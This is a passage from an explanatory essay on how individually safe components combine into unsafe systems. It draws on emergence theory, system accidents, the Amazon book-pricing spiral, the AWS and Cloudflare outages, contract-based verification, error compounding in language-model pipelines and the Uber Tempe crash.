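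*Strong emergence* is far more demanding. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes a similar definition from C. D. Broad (1925), in which even the most complete knowledge of the parts, in isolation or in other wholes, would not be enough to deduce the behavior of the whole. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear example, but others doubt there are any. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that science uses it.

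Bedau defends *weak emergence* instead. He starts with a system of small parts, a rule that determines how their states change, and external conditions such as the starting arrangement. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the conditions "but only by simulation", which means working through the changes step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. One starting pattern of just five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away. The rule determines everything that happens, but Bedau knew of no way to find out whether the pattern grows forever except to run it.

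The weak sense is enough for the safety question. If a hospital approves five programs one at a time, nobody there has tried to work out their joint behavior, so it doesn't matter whether a perfect reasoner could have deduced it. Bedau's definition is a little too strict for this purpose, because some dangerous interactions follow from a short formula without simulation, and an engineer who looks at one part at a time will miss those too. *Emergent behavior* here therefore means behavior of the whole that arises from interaction and that nobody can infer from any part examined alone.

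*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adopts a similar working definition for interacting AI systems, and adds that well-behaved components don't always produce a well-behaved whole. None of this requires the whole to have goals, or general capabilities that its components lack.

### Accidents in which every part works

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson distinguishes *component failure accidents*, in which one or more components fail, from *system accidents*, in which the harm comes from interactions among components, possibly without any of them failing. She takes the second term from Charles Perrow.

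One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The rule seemed sensible, since a computer responding to a fault it couldn't diagnose could easily make it worse. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. But the catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened as designed, and the contents escaped into the air.

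More reliable parts would not have prevented this. A better oil sensor would still have reported the low oil, and a more reliable computer would still have frozen the controls. Somebody had to notice that freezing the controls is dangerous in the minutes after the catalyst goes in.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, followed the same pattern. Investigators attributed it to spurious signals that the landing legs produced as they unfolded during descent. This noise was normal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines, and the craft fell to the surface.

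In her later book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson calls these *component interaction accidents*. She defines failure as not performing an intended function, which a component's requirements specify, so a component that meets its requirements hasn't failed, however bad the result. She adds that a component with no requirements, stated or assumed, cannot fail, because any behavior is acceptable. So "no part failed" can mean very little if nobody wrote down what the parts were supposed to do.

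It also follows that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any one part. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens at a given pressure, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that good scores on benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment are necessary but don't establish that a deployed AI system is safe, because they describe only the model, which is one component of the system. The paper gives the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

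Leveson writes that most software-related accidents have been system accidents. This is her expert judgment, and the paper gives no count to support it. Her cases show that premise 3 isn't always true, but they can't show how often safe parts combine badly, because nobody investigates the combinations that work.

### Two programs that priced a book

The smallest clear example involves two programs and no learned model. In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91.

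In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the first seller set its price to 0.9983 times the second's. Some hours later, the second seller set its price to 1.270589 times the first's. The first rule makes sense for a seller that has a copy in stock and wants to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, and had to charge enough to buy the book elsewhere and still make a profit.

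Let *b* be the second seller's price at the start of a round. The first seller moves to 0.9983*b*, and the second then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983*b*, or about 1.2684*b*. After *n* rounds the price is

*b* × (1.2684)ⁿ

which grows without limit because 1.2684 is greater than 1. The formula fits the prices that Eisen recorded. From the $3,536,675.57 that he saw on his second day of watching, eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93.

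Neither rule behaves oddly when the other price is fixed. Suppose the second seller's copy starts at $100 when both programs are running, and the rival's price is fixed at $100 in the other cases.

| Arrangement | Factor per round | Price after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting rule, rival's price fixed | None | $99.83 |
| Markup rule, rival's price fixed | None | $127.06 |
| Both rules together | 1.2684 | About $14.6 million |
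| Both together, with the markup cut to 0.1% | 0.9993 | $96.55 |

In the last row the product is below 1, so the spiral cannot start. The arrangement is mathematically stable, but prices slowly drift toward zero, so a seller would presumably want a minimum price as well. With the undercutting rule unchanged, the spiral starts once the markup exceeds about 0.17%.

Testing either program alone would not reveal the fault, because the spiral depends on the product of the two factors and each program contains only one of them. This is true even though the spiral isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense, since the formula directly gives the price after any number of rounds.

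Nobody seems to have been hurt, and buyers could always choose a used copy, but the programs repriced the book every day with no sign that anyone checked. Somebody noticed on April 19, when the first seller's price dropped to $106.23 and the second's soon followed to $134.97. If both rules had stayed in place after that, the price would have passed its old peak on the 51st round of repricing.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

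Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and a large part of the internet runs on it. On October 19 and 20, 2025, many of its services in northern Virginia failed for up to fourteen and a half hours. The messaging service Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a few automated programs that maintain address records.

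Programs find the database service DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. Those machines change all the time, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use for each of the service's names. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the records stay current even if one location fails.

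The sequence on October 19 went as follows.

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and started to work through the names. Unusually long delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly to every name, and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
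4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one. All addresses for the name disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the damage by hand. They identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the start.

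Other automated systems then prolonged the outage. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases lapsed. When it returned, the program tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively, but by then a backlog of network settings had built up, so new servers came online before their settings reached them. An automatic health check tested these servers, got failures, and withdrew healthy equipment. Engineers switched off part of that automation at 9:36 a.m. to get the capacity back.

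AWS blames this on a "latent defect", so it doesn't describe a case in which no part failed. It identifies the defect as a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. If the whole DNS management system counts as one part, that part plainly failed, because its job was to keep a correct record and it left an empty one.

Within the subsystem, checking a plan before applying it, retrying after a delay and deleting very old plans were all reasonable steps, and each program apparently did what its code told it to. AWS hasn't published the specifications, so outsiders can't tell whether the clean-up program was required never to delete a plan in use. If it was, the clean-up failed. If it wasn't, the requirements were incomplete, and the outage is the same kind of accident as the chemical reactor's. The claim that no part failed is therefore roughly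 true of the individual steps, though not of the subsystem as a whole.

The service ran three Enactors to be more reliable, but the race could not have happened with fewer than two. Leveson describes a similar case in a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software. Every software problem in flight testing came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Redundancy protects well against parts that break independently, but it also adds interactions.

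AWS owned all the parts, had designed them to work together and could test them as a whole, like the single developer Drexler mostly has in mind. This did not prevent the fault, but it helped a good deal afterwards. AWS could reconstruct the sequence of events, and it disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. Separate owners would have found both much harder.

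### When safety does carry over

Computer scientists have worked out conditions under which safe parts guarantee a safe whole. The method is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to Amir Pnueli. Each component has a contract (*A*, *G*), where *A* is what the component assumes about everything around it and *G* is what it guarantees if *A* holds. Suppose one component satisfies the contract (*A*, *B*) and the next satisfies (*B*, *C*). If *A* is true, the first component makes *B* true, and the second then makes *C* true. We can therefore conclude, without testing the combination, that the chain satisfies (*A*, *C*).

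Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) use automatic emergency braking as their example in *ScenicProver*, a tool for this kind of analysis. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a car travels at 20 meters per second toward a stationary vehicle, and the system has to leave a gap of at least 2 meters.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The air is clear | The distance estimate is within 1 meter of the truth |
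| Control | The estimate is within 1 meter of the truth | It orders full braking before the true distance falls below 29 meters |
| Brakes | The order to brake arrives | Within 0.1 seconds, the car starts to slow by 8 meters per second every second |

The control program can meet its guarantee by braking when the estimate reaches 30 meters. The estimate is at most 1 meter too high, so the true distance is at least 29 meters. The car covers up to 2 meters before the brakes act, which leaves at least 27, and stopping takes 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 meters. If the air is clear, the remaining gap is therefore at least 2 meters.

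Now suppose fog makes the estimate 4 meters too high. The order to brake comes at 26 meters and the brakes act at 24. The car needs 25 meters to stop, so it hits the other vehicle at 4 meters per second. No component has broken its contract, because perception guaranteed nothing in fog. This is a formal version of Leveson's second kind of accident. Premise 3 becomes true if we restate it with conditions: safe parts make a safe whole if the system and its surroundings satisfy every assumption and the guarantees together rule out the harm.

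Loops need more care than chains, because each part's guarantee may depend on the other's. In the case of the two pricing programs, the undercutting rule has the contract "if the rival's price is at most *X*, this price is at most 0.9983*X*". The markup rule has the same contract with 1.270589 in place of 0.9983. To show that prices stay within some limit *X*, the check must show that the price that comes back around the loop is at most *X*. The two contracts together guarantee only that it is at most 1.2684*X*, which is more than *X* for any positive price, so the check fails. If the second seller had added a maximum price of $200, the check would pass with *X* = 200, whatever the other seller did. Changing one part can therefore fix a fault that inspecting that part alone would not have found.

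Learned components fit this scheme badly, mainly because their contracts are hard to write. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls a formal specification for a perception component "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. The guarantee would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and developers train a model because they can't write that definition. Similarly, the guarantee for a language model that summarizes referral letters might be that the summary includes everything that matters to the doctor, but no one has a formal definition of what matters.

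The assumptions are just as problematic. A learned component works well on inputs similar to its training data, but "similar" is difficult to define or to check while the system runs. The proofs in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) assume, for simplicity, that the current conditions and the system's state fully determine how likely each perception error is. A smear on the lens would violate this assumption unless someone had listed smears among the conditions. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) says that verification methods still have difficulty connecting neural perception with guarantees about the whole system, and warns that a change in the environment can invalidate the assumptions of later components.

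Developers also retrain models. According to Vin and colleagues, even minor retraining can invalidate all the earlier analysis of a system tested as a single block. Contracts reduce the retesting, since only the changed component needs new tests, but somebody has to run those tests after every update. If a supplier updates a model remotely, the customer might not know.

Engineers can sometimes design around a component that has no contract. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system into conventional parts, which established methods can analyze, and perception parts, which they can't analyze precisely. It then analyzes the conventional parts under explicit assumptions about perception. Vin and colleagues go further with a braking example that uses the median reading of three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee the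 radar if the car ahead is wide enough and the laser if the air is free of rain and snow. The third sensor, a learned camera system, has no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some margin, the median lies between their readings or equals one of them, so it is accurate to within the same margin whatever the camera reports.

This is the kind of confinement that narrow components are supposed to provide, and here it is proven. But the proof covers only conditions in which the camera isn't needed. When the car ahead is narrow or snow is falling, the researchers have to rely on simulated tests and can state only a probability. Combining the proof with these tests still gave a stronger result than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. That gain depended on two conventional sensors whose makers were willing to guarantee them, and a chain made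 up entirely of language models has no component with an equivalent guarantee.

### Whether "emergent" just means badly analyzed

A skeptic could reply that none of these cases deserves a special word, and that "emergent" may just be what engineers call a hazard they forgot to look for. One multiplication is enough to predict the price spiral, race conditions are a standard topic in computer science courses, and careful reviewers of the reactor would have considered an alarm just after the catalyst went in. Chalmers gives this view some support, since he regards weak emergence as partly psychological, depending on what an observer finds difficult to deduce. Bedau holds instead that the need for simulation is a formal fact about the system, but his definition doesn't cover the price spiral.

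Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, examine a closely related complaint: some researchers argue that all safety analysis should consider people and organizations along with equipment, so systems of systems need no separate methods. Rae and Alexander think these researchers were right to question the distinction, but they keep it. They identify circumstances in which existing methods, including those designed to account for people and organizations, are unreliable at finding certain hazards. These circumstances cover only some of what people label systems of systems, so they argue that applying new techniques to everything with the label would be counterproductive. They recommend investing cautiously and paying close attention to what the techniques cost and what they find. Even Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*,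 calls his own term "infelicitous" and suggests "collaborative systems" instead.

The skeptic is right that the word "emergence" explains nothing and can serve as an excuse. Kroll and colleagues, who treat safety as emergent, reject the idea that disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions. In the cases they reviewed, people knew about the hazards beforehand, but organizations failed to act. Emergent behavior may be foreseeable to someone who examines how the components connect.

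Even if the problem was poor analysis, that doesn't make premise 3 true. The missing analysis was of the connections between the parts, which the premise implies nobody needs to analyze. Better analysis of each pricing program on its own would not have helped, because neither program contains the factor of 1.2684.

The analysis can also be very large. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such processes in about 5.6 trillion. Software tools can treat many of these orders as equivalent and search the rest, and analysts can use methods such as Leveson's STPA to look for hazards in the way components control one another. The analysis is therefore often feasible, at least for conventional software with written specifications, but the analyst needs access to all the parts. AWS had that access, whereas either of the two booksellers would have had to infer the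 other's rule from posted prices, as Eisen did. A hospital that connects tools from three suppliers may not get enough information from them to attempt the analysis.

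## Interface failures between learned components

An *interface* is the point where one component passes data, control or responsibility to another. It includes the assumptions each side makes about the handover, which engineers seldom write down in full. A hospital that connects tools from three suppliers may know the file format but not whether a risk score of 0.7 means that a patient has a 70% chance of illness or is among the riskiest 30% of patients.

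### Redmond's classification

Redmond's master's thesis, *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (2007), classifies the hazards that arise only when separate systems are joined, and tries the technique on American ballistic missile defense. He argues that joining systems creates no new kinds of accident, because an accident needs a source of energy and joining adds none. But it does create new ways for the same accidents to happen, and may make them far more likely. For example, a destroyer operating alone can fire a missile at the wrong target. If an aircraft supplies the destroyer's target data, an error on the aircraft can also cause that accident.

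This is relevant to premise 2, that no part has the ability or authority to do serious harm. An engineer who inspects what each part can do might list every possible harm and still badly misjudge how likely each is.

Redmond divides these *emergent hazards* into three categories and splits one of them, integration hazards, into three subtypes. The machine-learning examples below are hypothetical.

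| Hazard | Definition | Machine-learning example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconfiguration | Arises when the system of systems changes from one state to another | One customer-service program takes over a case from another without learning that the customer has already had a refund, and pays it again |
| Integration: interface | A failure or partial performance in one system crosses a defined interface and causes an accident in another | A transcriber drops the "not" from "not breathing normally", and the next program ranks the call as routine |
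| Integration: proximity | One system harms another by a route other than a defined interface | Two firms' trading models have no connection, but each learns from prices that the other moves |
| Integration: resource | Systems share too little of something, or claim the same piece of it | Two fraud models send their flags to the same reviewers |
| Interoperability | The receiver interprets a message differently from what the sender intended | A triage model's "urgent" means "within the hour", and the scheduling program books urgent patients for the same day |

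The resource example is easy to overlook because the shared resource is human attention. Five reviewers sharing 2,000 flags a day have 63 seconds for each. If a second model sends them another 2,000, that falls to about 31 seconds, even though nobody has changed the first model or its review procedure.

The categories have different implications for premise 3, that joining safe parts gives a safe whole. An interface hazard in Redmond's narrow sense starts with a failure inside a part, so a better part would help. An interoperability hazard can arise without any failure. The Mars Polar Lander's software, which registered a normal signal from the unfolding legs as a landing, fits that category well. Proximity and resource hazards can also arise while every system works normally.

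Real accidents don't always fit neatly into one category. Redmond's main example of an interface hazard is the shooting down of two US Army helicopters over Iraq by US Air Force fighters. By his account, a radar aircraft had correctly identified the helicopters as friendly, but they were reported to the fighter pilots as "unidentified". This could be classed as a failure aboard the radar aircraft or as a misunderstanding between two crews. The classification is probably most useful as a checklist, since an analyst who looks only for faults passing along the official connections would miss most of the hazards in the table.

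### How learned components go wrong at the joints

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) is an early account of the problems peculiar to learned components. "Technical debt" is a programmers' metaphor for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. The researchers worked at Google and based the paper on their experience with live systems, not on measurements. Engineers normally keep software manageable by drawing firm boundaries around each part, but these are hard to enforce around a learned component because nobody can write down exactly what it should do.

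Models often pass on a prediction as a bare number, with no measure of its uncertainty. Suppose a lending model returns a default risk of 8% for two applicants. The first has 15 years of repayments on file, so the true risk is almost certainly between 7% and 9%. The second has hardly any credit history, so the true risk could be anywhere from 2% to 30%. The next program receives 0.08 for both and treats them alike, whereas a loan officer with both files would probably ask the second applicant for more documents. Sculley and colleagues consider raw numbers like these a warning sign and argue that a prediction should carry information about which model produced it and how to use it.

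A threshold can turn a small error into a different action. If a rule freezes every account that scores above 0.9, an error that moves a score from 0.89 to 0.91 locks a customer out, while a larger error that moves a score from 0.2 to 0.5 has no effect. The number of people affected therefore depends more on how many scores lie close to the threshold than on the model's average error. If 1% of a million accounts score between 0.88 and 0.92, errors of 0.02 could change the outcome for as many as 10,000 customers. People often set these thresholds by hand, and a threshold that suited one version of a model may not suit the next.

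Retraining a model can change what its scores mean. Suppose a fraud model's scores have always been too high, so that only 60% of the accounts it scores at 0.9 are fraudulent. The team that freezes accounts has found by trial that a threshold of 0.85 works well. The model's owners then correct the scores, and the same accounts now score 0.6. The model has improved, but the freezing rule no longer catches those accounts. Sculley and colleagues warn that silently correcting a model's errors can disrupt a later model or rule that has adapted to them. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until someone has checked the new one, though the copy can go stale and costs money to maintain.

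The owners can warn the people who depend on their model only if they know who those people are. Once a score is in a log or shared database, an engineer may use it without asking. Sculley and colleagues call such users *undeclared consumers*. A marketing team might use the fraud score to decide who gets a discount. Nobody tested the score for that purpose, the fraud team won't think about discounts when it next retrains the model, and a diagram of the fraud system wouldn't show the connection. Access controls can prevent this, but they make useful data harder to get.

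Developers also stack models on top of each other. Suppose a model's delivery estimates are 10 minutes too low in one city. The local office trains a small second model to add about 10 minutes to each estimate, instead of retraining the first. When head office later fixes the first model, the local estimates become 10 minutes too high. With several layers, such a *correction cascade* can reach a deadlock in which improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

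Engineers confine components to narrow functions partly so that they are easy to replace. In the fraud and delivery examples, though, replacing a part with a better one makes the whole system worse. The new part meets its own specification, so it would pass a test of that part alone.

### Measured losses in chains of language models

Some recent experiments have measured how much handovers reduce performance. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that split the solving of mathematics problems into several calls to the same language model, with no planted errors. In the main design, the first of four stages lists the quantities in the problem and what has to be found, and each later stage works only from the previous stage's output. A second version is identical except that the later stages also receive the original problem. The difference in accuracy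 between the two versions is the loss due to the handovers.

The largest loss in the main tests was 40.5 percentage points, for gemma-3-12B, which solved 15.0% of 200 problems through the chain and 55.5% when every stage received the original problem. It solved 79.5% in a single call. On this set, 17 of 20 models showed a clear loss. On a second set, the researchers also tried a placebo that added much of the extra text but masked all but at most one word of the problem. The placebo recovered none of the loss, so the loss apparently came from missing content and not from shorter inputs.

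Simple changes helped a good deal. In a three-stage version, asking the stage that listed the quantities to include the relationships between them cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7. When only one stage could see the original problem again, showing it to the stage after the handover that lost information worked better for all seven models than showing it to the stage before. On one of the two problem sets, showing it to the earlier stage was worse than no repair.

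Bu and colleagues tested only open-weight models with up to 24 billion parameters, and they warn against assuming that the figures carry over to other kinds of work. Losses were smaller on the one non-mathematical task they could measure cleanly. Their preregistered rule for predicting which stage would suffer failed its test, so developers have to measure each handover. A newer model, gemma-4-12B, still lost 37.0 points on the same design. A stronger model might write better intermediate messages, but no model can recover a fact missing from its input unless it can infer it from something else.

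A message can lose information the next component needs and still have the right format. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) distinguishes an output that the next program can read from one that contains enough sound evidence for the next stage to do its job. In all nine comparisons, stages succeeded less often with degraded evidence than with clean evidence. A check that confirms only the format would not show whether the evidence is sufficient.

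Checks at the end of a chain may also come too late to catch fabrications. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined chains in which successive language models research, analyze, write and review. Without verification, 60.7% of fabricated claims survived to the end, compared with 58.4% when the final output was verified. The probability that a fabrication escaped correction rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last. The paper attributes this rise to rewriting that destroys the information needed to verify the original claim. This matters for premise 4 because organizations often put a person at the end of the chain, and a person who read only the final document would face the same difficulty.

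Better handovers can make a chain of models worth using instead of a single model. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), chains without clear roles and checks performed worse than a competent single model, while structured handovers reliably raised accuracy.

### The arithmetic of chained error

If each stage of a chain is right with probability *p*, the simplest estimate of the chance that all *n* stages are right is *pⁿ*. Five stages that are each right 98% of the time give 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, and twenty give 0.98²⁰, or 66.8%. For a twenty-stage chain to be right 95% of the time, each stage would need to be right about 99.7% of the time.

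This is a useful warning to anyone who approves components one at a time, since 98% may sound acceptable for each. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, that any error spoils the result, and that each stage does as well inside the chain as it did in testing, and the answer changes a lot when these assumptions change.

| Assumption | Five stages | Twenty stages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, any of which spoils the result | 90.4% | 66.8% |
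| Every stage fails on the same 2% of cases | 98% | 98% |
| No two stages ever fail on the same case | 90% | 60% |
| Independent errors, but checks repair half of them | 95.1% | 81.8% |
| The first stage is right 98% of the time and each later one only 90%, because its inputs are worse than its test data | 64.3% | 13.2% |

Correlated errors can make a chain of this kind more accurate than the formula predicts, because several errors on one case spoil only that case. But when components are supposed to check each other, correlated errors make the system less reliable. If two checkers each miss 2% of problems independently, 0.04% of problems get past both. If they miss the same problems, 2% get past both, which is 50 times as many. A company that uses the same language model to write a summary and check it may be closer to the second figure. Warning systems with several channels raise the same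 concern.

A later stage *absorbs* an error when it corrects the error or when the error doesn't affect its output. A misspelled street name in a transcript probably won't change how urgent the call is rated. Thresholds absorb most errors in the scores they receive, but they magnify errors in scores near the cutoff.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how an error's effect on accuracy depends on where it enters a system. They arranged language models in six kinds of workflow, including chains, debates and votes, and had them answer questions that require facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when the researchers gave a single agent erroneous information, and by 16 to 27 points when they put the error in the input that the agents shared. More agents received the error in the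 second case, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation. But the second case resembles an ordinary situation in which several supposedly independent components read the same faulty record.

Errors are *amplified* when one stage's mistake makes later stages more likely to fail or makes the final mistake larger. The formula includes the number of errors but not their size, so it can't describe the two booksellers' programs, which together raised the price by 27% each round. It also doesn't account for the losses that Bu and colleagues found, because a stage that does well on complete problems may do badly when given another stage's notes.

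Even the 98% figure is uncertain. The first model in a chain often plans the work for the others, and in *Traceability and Accountability* the planner GPT-4o introduced errors in 11% of cases on a programming test and 40% on a test drawn from academic exams. GPT-4o is an old model, but the difference between tasks matters more here than the rates themselves. Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, adopts Redmond's classification and argues that guessing the probabilities of such hazards is often counterproductive, because the risks usually have no precedent and a small change to one system can alter them greatly.

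Someone with access to all the components can predict the effects of errors better by measuring than by guessing. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined the results according to how the agents were connected to predict how strongly an error would affect the final answer. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that left out the intermediate steps. The method ranked the effects better than it estimated their size. It also required about 100 measurements per agent, which would be difficult for someone who owns only one tool in another party's workflow.

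### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

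One part of Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The next predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behavior of objects with that label. Another then adjusted the car's speed and steering to avoid a collision.

At the first handover, the path predictor ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed, as though the object were new. It also treated anything labelled "other" as standing still.

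| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
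| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked Herzberg for the entire 5.6 seconds, and her successive positions should have shown that she was crossing the road. The predictor discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. In assume-guarantee terms, it worked only on the assumption that labels were stable, which the classifier did not guarantee. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's statement to the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The revision included other changes, so this doesn't show what the tracking fix alone would have achieved.

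The crash involved flaws in individual components as well as in how they worked together. The classifier never recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Yet the system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. Uber knew that a system under development would mislabel objects, so the rest of the system needed to handle wrong labels.

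A second assumption was that the human operator could take over from the software in an emergency. The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. The car traveled about 60 feet in that second. By then it could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and in such cases the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, not the hardest braking allowed. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

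The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals (a proximity hazard, in Redmond's terms), and because the brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands (a resource conflict). Turning off the backup avoided both hazards but removed a layer of protection that Uber's software did not fully replace. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that both systems could stay on.

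An operator who watched the road instead of waiting for the software could have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as contributing causes. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing cameras.

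The operator could take control of the car and could see the road for herself through the windshield, but she wasn't watching it. The NTSB considers this a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber's software left emergencies to her, but she apparently relied on the software, so for most of those 5.6 seconds nobody reviewed the car's decision to keep driving.

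### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score every request for signs that it comes from a bot, an automated program. Website owners can then block requests based on the score. The model reads a file that lists its *features*, the traits it uses to make a prediction. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sends it to the whole network to keep up with changing bots.

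On November 18, 2025, this arrangement disrupted much of Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare (2025), the company's account published the same day, traces the outage to an apparently unrelated improvement to database permissions. A query asked for the columns of a table without naming a database. It implicitly assumed that only one database would be visible. The new permissions made a second one visible, so the query returned duplicates and more than doubled the number of rows. The program that read the resulting file allowed at most 200 features, which seemed generous because the model used about 60. The file exceeded that limit, the program could not handle this properly, and visitors received error pages.

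Whoever wrote the query made a wrong assumption about what the database would show, and whoever wrote the receiving program wrongly assumed that a file from inside the company would be small enough. The model did not malfunction, and the same failure could have happened with an ordinary list of rules. But the product needed constant updates, and the fast route that delivered them also delivered the bad file. One company owned all the parts, as in the AWS outage a month earlier.

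Customers still on an older version of the network software saw no error pages, but every request received a bot score of zero. The zero meant that scoring had failed, but customers' bot-blocking rules treated it as evidence of a bot and turned away many legitimate visitors. This was both an interoperability hazard and a case of a number being passed on without the information needed to interpret it. The newer software's error pages were more disruptive, but they made the failure obvious.

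Engineers took about three hours to stop the bad files. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31 UTC, and people started investigating a minute later. At first the network kept recovering and failing again, because only part of the database had the new permissions and each new file could be good or bad. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's separately hosted status page coincidentally went down too. The engineers had the authority and skill to act but misread the evidence. They stopped the creation of new files at 14:24 and then restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

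Reviewing each file beforehand would not have been practical, since there was a new one every five minutes, or 288 a day. People could instead have approved a rule that rejects any file with more than 200 features and keeps the last good one. Cloudflare has said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and add more switches for turning features off across the network.

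Customers had less control. A website owner whose rules were blocking real visitors could change them in Cloudflare's dashboard, but most customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed in the same outage.

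## Operational independence and how it is lost

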